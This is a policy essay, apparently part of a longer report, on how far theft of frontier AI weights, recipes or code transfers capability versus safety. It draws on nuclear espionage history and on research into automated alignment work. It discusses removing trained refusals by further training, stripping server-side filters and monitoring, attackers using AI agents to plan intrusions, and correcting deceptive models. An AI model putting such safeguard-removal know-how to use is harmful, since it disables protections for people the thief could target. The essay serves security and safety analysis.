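| Recipe | No | Yes, for methods that improve a finished model | Most useful here, given chips, data and engineers | A better starting point | Sometimes a few sentences |

Even a complete recipe only explains how to build an existing model. To build its successor, researchers have to decide what to change and which experiments to run. *The know-how that capability theft leaves behind* discusses this skill.

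### Open-weight models as a substitute for stolen ones

There is no public case of a stolen frontier model to study. The closest substitute is an open-weight model, which people with no connection to the developer routinely run. For example, Fireworks AI, the American company that hackers breached in October 2026, hosts copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, though it made neither model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists these copies among the models it follows.

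Outsiders can get dangerous work out of such models too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each.

Running a stolen model would probably be harder than experience with openly released models suggests. Developers who publish weights generally also publish the architecture and instructions, and volunteers update free serving software to support the model. Someone who stole only a closed model's weights would have none of this. But an intelligence service capable of the theft could probably also hire engineers to make up for what was missing.

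The evidence on attackers is weaker than it first appears. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them locally and change their settings. They cited CrowdStrike's finding that a group it calls Vapor Panda, and links to China, had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The group used a tool called ARTEX, which lets a language model plan an intrusion and choose the commands. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, but that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of only nine. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at decision points.

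This shows that attackers can use a model without its developer's help, but not that they ran the weights themselves. ARTEX works with many models, including ones that a company hosts and sells access to, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains. Vapor Panda may have sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service or another company's, in which case the provider could in principle have cut it off.

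A smaller campaign that Kaspersky described in November may be a closer match. Chinese-speaking attackers broke into schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, and according to Help Net Security the language model ran on the attackers' own control server. If that is accurate, nobody else could have monitored the model or switched it off. The attackers took over administrator accounts three to four days after installing the AI agent. TeamT5's researchers say Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek because it is capable, cheap to run and customisable, and has weak guardrails. For the same reasons, an attacker might settle for a free model instead of stealing a better one.

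### How quickly a stolen model ages

A thief gets a model as it was on the day it was copied, while competing models keep improving. GPT-4 led Epoch's index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which covers the same research, reports that the lead changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

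A model loses its value more slowly than the seven-week figure suggests, because one that slips to second place may be only slightly worse than the new leader. A better measure is how long the recipient would have to wait to get an equally good model without stealing it. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October it put the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months. It also found that Chinese models in general have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

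If *L* is this wait, counted from the model's release, *a* is the model's age when the thief takes it, and *C* is the time needed to get it working, then the recipient's advantage over what it could have had anyway lasts *L* − *a* − *C*. If *L* is four months, the model is a month old and setup takes a week, the advantage lasts a little under three months. If the model is stolen two months before release instead, the advantage lasts nearly six months. The thief who copies at one megabit per second for nine months ends up with no advantage.

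Given these numbers, Nevo's 2024 suggestion that a stolen model might put an attacker years ahead looks like an overestimate, at least for anyone able to run the best open-weight models. But he was less worried about competition than about someone using a model to do "something terrible", and a stolen model can still be used for that after a better one comes out. How much danger the theft adds still depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. If an equally dangerous one appears four months later, the theft brought the danger forward by four months.

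Ding and Anderson report that, after the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. If developers keep doing this, open models will take longer to match the dangerous abilities of stolen ones, even if the gap in general capability doesn't grow, and stolen weights would stay valuable to attackers for longer.

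Insights can last much longer than any one model. Developers still build on the transformer, which researchers published in 2017, though other techniques are out of date within weeks. Insights are therefore the stolen material most likely to keep its value, but they are also the hardest to use. This makes the first premise strongest for running a model, which takes a file, rented chips and a few competent engineers, and weakest for building the next one. A recipient that wants only to misuse a model may need to steal weights just once, while one that relies on stolen weights to keep up with the leaders has to steal again every few months.

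## The know-how that capability theft leaves behind

The main objection to the argument is that a stolen recipe is hard to use without skilled people. If capability also depends on unwritten knowledge, thieves get less capability than they hoped, and the asymmetry between capability and safety shrinks.

The strongest form of the objection is that capability work and safety work are so similar. An engineer who sees an odd bump in a training graph has to decide whether to ignore it or stop an expensive run, just as a safety tester who sees an odd answer has to decide whether to ignore it or delay a release. Both learned to make such decisions from colleagues and earlier mistakes, and a thief who copies the files doesn't get what either of them learned. So it isn't obvious why theft should transfer capability any better than safety.

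Several countries have tried to build an atomic bomb from someone else's design, and their experience is the best evidence of how much a lack of unwritten knowledge slows copying.

### Bombs built from someone else's plans

Some Manhattan Project physicists expected the atomic bomb itself to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that putting one together would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough plutonium. In May 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, guessed that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, who used this history to ask whether written knowledge is enough to build a bomb.

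Much of the unexpected work was practical. The first plutonium bombs worked by *implosion*, in which a shell of explosives compresses a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. The principle is easy to state, but the staff at Los Alamos had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, how to set them off at almost the same moment at every point, and how to make containers that could hold molten plutonium.

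By the late 1980s the American weapons laboratories had put much of what they knew into computer programs of up to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff, and the designers among them insisted that the programs were not enough. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful, and the country had only about fifty good designers.

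These people had a motive to stress their own judgment, since most did not want a ban on nuclear testing and could argue that judgment depended on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment. They also concede that most of their interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. A simple bomb may need much less judgment.

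Britain was unusually well placed to copy the American atomic bomb. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and afterwards they helped to write a manual from memory. The British still took five years to build a bomb, longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. None of the returning scientists knew how to make crucibles for molten plutonium. The team never found a way to stop its explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so it filled the gaps with PVC tape. A 1944 plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, including reactors, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

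It is hard to tell from most of these histories how much of the delay came from missing know-how, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which usually took far more people and money than designing the bomb. Pakistan may be an exception. US officials have said that China gave it a detailed bomb design, and Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan apparently still needed several years to master implosion. The evidence is second-hand and concerns a secret programme, but if it is right, the plans and the material were not enough on their own.

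Missing know-how delayed these countries without stopping them. MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing in the mid-1990s, found that the first tests by countries other than the United States all seemed to have succeeded. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely failed. Later steps were often easier. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the transition faster than the Americans had. If AI is similar, a company that has already trained one large model will need much less help with the next one than a beginner needs with its first.

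### What Soviet spies saved

The closest historical parallel to stealing an AI recipe is the Soviet theft of American bomb secrets. The physicist Yakov Terletsky joined the security service's atomic espionage department after the war and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American documents, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union received the implosion design from two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Having two sources gave Soviet officials some confidence that the design would work and wasn't American disinformation.

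Soviet scientists were already working on a design of their own, but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. They tested the copy in August 1949, four years after receiving Fuchs's material. That was slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Yuli Khariton, who led the work on the bomb, later said that his colleagues had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. He had reason to emphasise his team's contribution, but the details partly support his claim. Even with a description of the finished bomb, Soviet engineers had to work out how to cast large blocks of explosive and detonate them together, and the country had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

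Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. Counting from 1945, espionage would then have cut the project from six or seven years to four, or by at least a third. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), considers it an open question whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he accepts that the spies spared the scientists a good deal of uncertainty. Holloway's figure is an informed guess, but it is more plausible than zero, since checking a working design should usually take less time than inventing one. A third is a large saving, but smaller than 10,000 pages of secrets might suggest.

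Holloway also argued that Soviet scientists could make good use of the stolen material because they were already advanced. A less advanced recipient gains less from the same material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's enrichment programme, apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis finds it entirely unclear who in Libya could have used it.

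Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying weapons has become harder because weapons have become much more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to produce fighter aircraft that rivalled American ones, despite trying reverse engineering and cyber-espionage. They explain in War on the Rocks that a very small imperfection can make a whole modern weapon system fail. Their example in The Washington Post is the turbofan engine, where deviations of a tenth of a millimetre matter. China had not yet learned to make these engines reliably.

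They allow that stolen data can be decisive in one situation, when a country has nearly finished a project and may need only a few specific facts, such as how to produce a particular material. Engineers on the F-117, an American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10% of the work cost 40% of the total. This fits Holloway's view of the Soviet scientists, and it suggests that companies only slightly behind will gain the most from a stolen AI recipe.

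In other respects, aircraft are a poor guide to AI models. Someone with a perfect drawing of a turbine blade still has to make the blade, and it may not come out perfect, whereas a copied program or weights file is identical to the original. The difficulties that Gilli and Gilli describe apply much more strongly to the chips that AI runs on, which a thief does have to manufacture.

### Three physicists and a library

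An American experiment from the 1960s seems to contradict all this. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how officials worried about the spread of nuclear weapons set up the Nth Country Experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design had to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They began in the university library, where they found a lot of useful material that the US government had released to promote civilian nuclear power.

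They finished in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer at Livermore eventually told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. According to Nautilus, this proved that the obstacle to building a bomb was access to uranium or plutonium, not scientific know-how.

This conclusion goes too far. When the physicists wanted a test result, they wrote a description of the test, and an intermediary passed it to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. A small country would have had to run those tests with its own explosives and instruments. Nobody built the bomb, so the three physicists never had to cast plutonium or find a crucible to melt it in. They also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which one of them later acknowledged was an advantage.

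The experiment does show that a few capable people can work out a design from published material, including parts that the government was trying hard to keep secret. That agrees with the British experience, in which the returning scientists could explain the bomb's principle and list its components but could not make all of them. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people who took short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, so they do not claim that the practical barrier is always high.

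The experiment suggests that secret ideas in AI are easy to overrate. Competent outsiders may be able to work out much of a recipe without stealing it, as the three physicists did, in which case theft saves them less than it seems to. What they can't work out from publications is more likely to be how to carry out the training than the general method.

### Research taste and large training runs

The unwritten knowledge AI researchers mention most often is *taste*, the ability to tell which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described it in a 2016 guide for doctoral students. When a student proposes a problem, the adviser's eyes roll or light up before either of them has worked through the reasons. In that moment the adviser has weighed the problem's importance and difficulty, and what others have already tried. Students acquire taste over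 years of watching such reactions, so a thief could copy every document on the adviser's computer without getting it.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, has reported that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley have much better research taste than beginners, and that professors have better taste still. But the companies most likely to benefit from a stolen recipe do not rely on beginners. Taste protects the leading team's advantage after a theft only to the extent that its taste is better than that of its closest rivals, and nobody seems to have measured that difference.

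The number of experiments the recipient can run also matters. A laboratory short of chips depends more on taste, because it has to guess which idea to try instead of trying ten and keeping the one that works. Stolen research notes could partly make up for the shortage, because a list of the nine ideas that failed would save the recipient from testing them.

Large training runs require another kind of experience, and Meta has published unusually detailed accounts of its runs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team trained a language model with 175 billion weights on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. When the model's error suddenly shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved version, reduced the *learning rate* (how far each training step changes the weights) and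 tried again. Deciding when to do this and how much to reduce the rate took judgment.

Meta released the team's logbook, so much of this experience is now available to anyone. Some of it has also become software, which a thief can copy. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of a much larger run, on about 16,000 chips. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Automated systems handled the rest, doing part of the work that had taken up engineers' nights in 2022.

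Handling broken hardware is the easiest part to automate, however. If a model trains smoothly but turns out worse than expected, no alarm goes off, and the cause could be in the data, the settings or a subtle bug. Researchers test most choices on small models first, which costs far less than exploding a bomb, so a recipient could probably rebuild missing know-how faster than a nuclear programme could. But some problems appear only at full scale, where each attempt takes weeks and a lot of money, and an experienced team will have seen some of those problems before.

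### Know-how that changes employers

A recipient without experienced people can try to hire them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States worried that unemployed weapons scientists would take their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. Carrigan found that this exodus never happened. Countries that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad and come home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. There have been exceptions. Dennis reports that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach its engineers how to make fast-acting detonators.

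AI researchers change employers much more freely than bomb designers did. Tom Brown, who was first author on the GPT-3 paper, and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in the spring of 2023, and by September it had published a small but competitive model. No public evidence suggests that either company took weights or code from its founders' former employers.

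These cases support the objection by suggesting that experienced people matter a great deal, since both companies quickly did what many better-funded organisations could not. But they also weaken it by showing that know-how can lawfully leave a developer with a few employees, so a determined and wealthy recipient need not go without it. Money and published research also helped both companies, and it's hard to say how much of their speed came from the founders' experience.

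The know-how also doesn't have to come from the leading companies. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers they could trace had never studied or worked outside China. These researchers could read the same papers as everyone else and learn the rest by training models themselves. A stolen recipe would help such a team far more than it would have helped Libya's engineers, because the team could already do most of the work.

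Stolen files are more useful to a recipient that also hires the people who wrote them. Someone who obtains a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code may struggle to understand why it does certain things, while one former employee of the originator could answer many of those questions in an afternoon. A recipient therefore has a stronger reason to recruit these people once it has stolen the files.

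### Can the stolen model supply what is missing?

Unlike an atomic bomb, a language model can at least try to explain how to build another like it. A recipient could also ask a stolen model to repair its own serving software, interpret the originator's code or suggest the next experiment. If its answers are good enough, the model can substitute for some of the originator's staff.

Kirgis and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering. The original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

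Two cases can't establish a general rule, and researchers may be hard to satisfy when someone else answers their question differently. Still, we would expect this pattern if engineering is easier to automate than research taste. A stolen model of that quality could do much of the work of adapting code to unfamiliar chips, which used to require a team. It would be less dependable for deciding which research to pursue, and a recipient without good researchers might not notice when its recommendations were bad.

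A recipient might also want a model to supply practical skill in another field. Hong and colleagues examined whether models can do this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a wet laboratory, where people handle real liquids and living cells. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models. Both attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps scientists take to build a virus from genetic material.

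In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. That is roughly four people against five, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may also have made success less likely.

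Collins's distinction between kinds of tacit knowledge helps explain why a model that does well on written biology questions might help so little at the bench. Some of what the novices lacked was probably bodily skill, which they could only acquire through practice, however good the advice was. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so its models are now more than a year old. Newer ones may give better advice or interpret photographs of a failed experiment more accurately.

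The trial is more relevant to someone who steals a model to misuse it in a laboratory than to someone who wants to train a better model. Training happens almost entirely on computers, where an agent can run the commands and read the results itself, so if models come to supply missing know-how, they will probably do so in AI research before they do in wet laboratories.

### The finished product

A simple objection to the nuclear evidence is that stolen weights are a finished product, whereas Soviet spies stole a description of a bomb that their country then needed four years to build. The weights already reflect the judgment that went into choosing the data and rescuing the training run, so the recipient can use them without knowing how either was done. The proper comparison would be a thief who stole a working bomb and could then duplicate it for almost nothing.

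Finished products aren't always usable. Dennis recalls that Libya's ruler, Muammar Qadhafi, bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. But a language model is unusually easy to operate, since people give it instructions in ordinary language, and plenty of engineers already know how to run similar models on rented chips. So the reply holds for running a stolen model.

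It fails for stolen recipes. A recipe describes how to make a model, as Fuchs's material described how to make a bomb, and the recipient still has to do the work with its own people and equipment. The nuclear cases suggest that this work takes longer than the thief expects, but that the theft still saves useful time. There is no good evidence on how the saving in AI would compare. It could be larger than a third, because a copied program runs exactly as the original did, or smaller, because so much of the general method is already public.

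The reply also fails for successor models. A thief who took every file would know how the originator built its current model and perhaps what it planned to try next, but would not have the people who will decide what to do when those plans go wrong. Taste matters most here, because stolen insights help with later models only if somebody can tell which still apply.

A less obvious gap is the know-how for repairs. American weapons plants used to ask designers at the laboratories whether nicks and scratches on bomb components mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. A weights file doesn't scratch or corrode, but the recipient may have to change the things around it. Suppose it compresses a stolen model to fit on fewer chips, and the model then starts losing track of long tasks. The recipient's engineers may need weeks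 to find a cause that the originator's might recognise at once. Unless it steals again, the recipient also misses every correction the originator makes after the theft.

A competent team can probably fix most such faults, because people who run open-weight models have encountered many of them and discuss them in public. A recipient should therefore lose some time and model quality to repairs, but still be able to use the model.

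The objection therefore weakens the argument about some thefts but barely affects it for others. Suppose a recipient needs a year to build an adequate safety practice (*S*) and starts immediately. If it steals weights and gets them running in two weeks (*C*), it has a working model without adequate safety for about fifty weeks. Even if missing know-how doubles the setup time, that period shrinks by only two weeks. If it instead steals a recipe and needs nine months to train a model from it, the unsafe period is three months, and a further three-month delay from missing know-how would eliminate it. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values.

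Stolen code falls in between, because the objection applies to training code but hardly to serving code. The objection applies most to a recipient that wants to build the originator's next model before the originator does, especially if it is short of chips and can't hire experienced researchers. It applies least to a recipient that wants to run or lightly adapt a finished model, because that recipient doesn't need most of the know-how that stayed behind.

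## The parts of safety that can be copied

Developers have turned much of their safety work into trained behaviour, software and documents, which are as easy to copy as a training recipe. This weakens the second premise, that the safety of a developer's models depends largely on practices and judgment that nobody can copy. How much it does so depends on which parts come with stolen weights and which still work without the people who made them.

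### Refusals and character in the weights

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, and so is its general manner, such as whether it admits when it is unsure. A stolen copy therefore starts out with both. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Someone who stole Claude's weights would get whatever character that training had produced.

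Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals through further training, with far less effort than it took to train the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. They think a determined person with the weights can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. Some researchers are trying to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would take nearly as much work as retraining the model. Bengio and colleagues, cited in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), consider this work promising but so far hard to do robustly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), even the best methods of this kind withstand only a limited amount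 of deliberate tampering.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to obey people merely because they have gained control of its weights. A stolen model might therefore refuse some of the thief's requests. But a model usually can't tell from a request whose computer it is running on, and the thief could train this refusal away like any other.

Much of a model's trained behaviour protects its user, and a thief has good reason to keep it. Training that discourages a model from inventing facts or agreeing with its user's mistakes makes the model better for him too. He mainly wants to remove the refusals that protect other people from him.

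A recipient can also lose safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues note that even harmless further training can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe before. A company that adapts a stolen model to its own language or products might weaken the model's refusals, and wouldn't find out unless it tested them.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives more lasting protection. If a model never learned much about pathogens, removing its refusals won't supply the missing knowledge, so the thief has to find the material and teach it to the model. Bengio and colleagues report that this approach can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities. It seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and Casper and colleagues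 mention one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, that didn't work. It is also unclear whether the approach can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Developers who publish their weights have the strongest reason to filter the data in this way, since they can't rely on safeguards outside the weights. A developer that expects to keep its weights private can leave the knowledge in the model and block dangerous requests on its own servers. A stolen closed model might therefore contain more dangerous knowledge than an openly released model of the same general ability.

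### Safeguards on the originator's servers

When a customer uses a closed model, software on the originator's servers checks each request for signs of misuse before passing it to the model, and may check the answer before sending it to the customer. The originator can also keep records, look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and limit or close an account.

None of this works unless the originator receives the requests, which it doesn't when a recipient runs the weights on its own computers. Nevo said in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that monitoring "no longer matters" at that point.

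A thief could also steal the filtering software, and it would probably run. It wouldn't protect anyone from the thief, who could switch it off. But a recipient that sold access to the stolen model might want filters to control what its customers did, if only to avoid trouble with its own government. It would have to keep updating them as customers found ways around them. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, even at the companies that built them.

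The original developer can also withdraw a faulty model from its own service. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues use this case to show that a developer gives up the ability to withdraw a model when it publishes the weights. The same applies to theft, because a copy stolen before OpenAI withdrew the faulty version would have kept the fault.

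Developers can build an identifying pattern into a model's weights or behaviour, which might later help prove where a suspicious model came from. Bengio and colleagues say that making such marks survive changes to the model is an open problem. A mark also wouldn't help if the thief used the model only in private.

### Tests, specifications and safety cases

An *evaluation suite* is a set of test questions or simulated situations, with software to run them and score the results. It doesn't come with the weights, but a recipient can download many suites for free. One is Petri, which, according to Anthropic, puts a model through simulated conversations to see whether it misbehaves. The recipient can get a score without the makers' help, but somebody still has to judge what the score means, which takes skill (see *Safety culture and trained judgment*).

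A *behaviour specification*, such as Claude's constitution, sets out how a model should act. Anthropic has given up its copyright in the constitution, so anyone may use it for any purpose without asking, including to train a rival model. Anthropic says that it also gives Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and that these often contain detailed knowledge Claude lacks by default. They are written down, so a thief who found them could copy them too.

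Specifications go out of date. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in autumn 2026, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #193*, so a copy from the summer no longer describes what the company wants. A specification also doesn't explain how to get a model to follow it. Similarly, a recipient can adopt the text of any of the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025 without having anyone who could carry it out.

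*Safety cases* come closest to recording judgment in writing. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that its precautions are good enough. Toner told the Senate that developers make many judgment calls about how to test for risks, which results are acceptable and how to deal with uncertainty, and that a published safety case would reveal at least a high-level version of that thinking. A recipient who read one would learn which results worried the originator and why it decided to go ahead.

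A safety case applies to a particular model in a particular setting. Suppose a developer argues that its model's knowledge of chemistry is tolerable because filters catch dangerous questions and staff review suspicious accounts. If somebody runs the stolen model without the filters or the staff, the argument fails, even though every test result in it is still correct. They would need a new safety case for their own setting and could reuse only parts of the old one.

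| | Where it is | Does a theft of weights bring it? | Does it work without its makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and character | In the weights | Yes | Yes, until the holder removes or accidentally weakens them |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Missing from the weights | Yes, the gap comes too | Yes, until the holder teaches the model what is missing |
| Filters | Separate software, usually on the originator's servers | No | Yes, if the recipient copies them and leaves them on, but they need updates |
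| Monitoring and account controls | The originator's servers, records and staff | No | No |
| Evaluation suites | Code and data, many of them public | No, but many are free to download | They produce scores, which someone has to interpret |
| Behaviour specifications and safety frameworks | Documents, many of them public | No, but anyone can read the public ones | As guidance only |
| Safety cases | Mostly the originator's internal documents | No | Only where their assumptions still hold |

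### A safety technique worth stealing

Some techniques make a model both safer and more useful, so a thief who doesn't care about safety may still take them. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use as their example of an insight worth stealing. In its usual form, the developer trains a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

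Researchers published the method in 2017. Stealing it before then would have given a thief better-aligned models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count as a capability advantage. The thief would have wanted the method because people prefer a model that does what they ask, and would also have acquired one of the main tools of AI safety.

Preference training rewards whatever answers the raters prefer. If the originator tells raters to choose a polite refusal over directions for making a poison, the model learns to refuse. A recipient can use the same code to train the model to comply, by telling raters to always choose the more helpful answer. So the method makes safety training possible, but whether the model becomes safer depends on the recipient's instructions to raters.

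A thief may also be able to copy the originator's decisions about which answers are better. Toner lists collections of rankings and ratings among the training datasets that AI companies treat as trade secrets. Someone who stole such a collection would have thousands of judgments, including some about when to refuse, in a form that a computer can use directly. He wouldn't necessarily have the reasons behind them, which he would need for cases unlike those in the collection.

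This overlap means that theft transfers some kinds of safety much more easily than others. A recipient will gladly use anything that makes the model more truthful or better at following instructions, but may leave out training that makes the model less useful to them, even if they have everything needed to do that training well.

### Can the stolen model do safety research?

A newer problem for the second premise is that models have begun to do some safety work themselves. If a model can find and correct bad behaviour in another model, a thief who takes its weights gets some of the original developer's safety skill as well as the results of that skill.

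The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the models they worked on were small, with roughly two to seven billion weights.

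For each problem, one group of agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. Separate software scored the result, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again. They were not allowed to train the target on a stronger model's answers or use test data, and another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce these rules.

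Chen and colleagues measured each problem with three to five public benchmarks. If the untrained model scored *b* on a benchmark and the trained one scored *s*, the method had closed (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of it. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, so an agent couldn't get a good score by improving on one test and ignoring the others. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

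The agents made progress on all ten problems. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The leading method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri's simulated conversations of one, three or five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of problem and length.

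Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing a result. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20%, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Starting the agents off with a human researcher's idea didn't help them. This result matters more for the argument about theft, because it suggests that a recipient without experienced safety researchers might lose little on problems of this kind.

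In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model than Opus 4.8, tried to correct the same ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Attackers who steal unfinished weights, as they apparently did from Fireworks AI, could end up with a similar model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the early version had already had some training relevant to safety. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve results on the same audit tool that produced the final score, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

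Other work also suggests this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces several kinds of bad behaviour with very little human help, and Anthropic had earlier set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on another alignment problem. All of these projects come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and test the company's own models, so Anthropic has an interest in the results. But it has released the software for A3 and for the August study, so others can check the claims. The release also means that a recipient with a capable enough model wouldn't need to steal the software.

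If these results hold up, *S*, the time a recipient needs to build an adequate safety practice, is much shorter for one class of problems, well-known faults. Sixty hours is less than the two weeks a recipient might need to get a stolen model running, so a recipient that wanted to correct these faults might not go through a long period when it could use the capability but not make it safe.

The class is limited, though, to problems that people already understand well. Chen and colleagues first called their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". People had already identified the ten problems, built tests for them and checked that the tests worked. If a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, an agent has no way to measure whether it is making progress. Even existing tests need revision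 as more capable models find them easy. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would last if a developer then trained the model extensively for other tasks, as a recipient building its own products might do.

They also expect harder safety problems to take longer. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days, so each experiment could need many long runs. They worry that safety will then improve more slowly than capability, because capability is usually easier to measure. This would lengthen *S* again, for originators as well as thieves, on the problems that matter most in advanced models.

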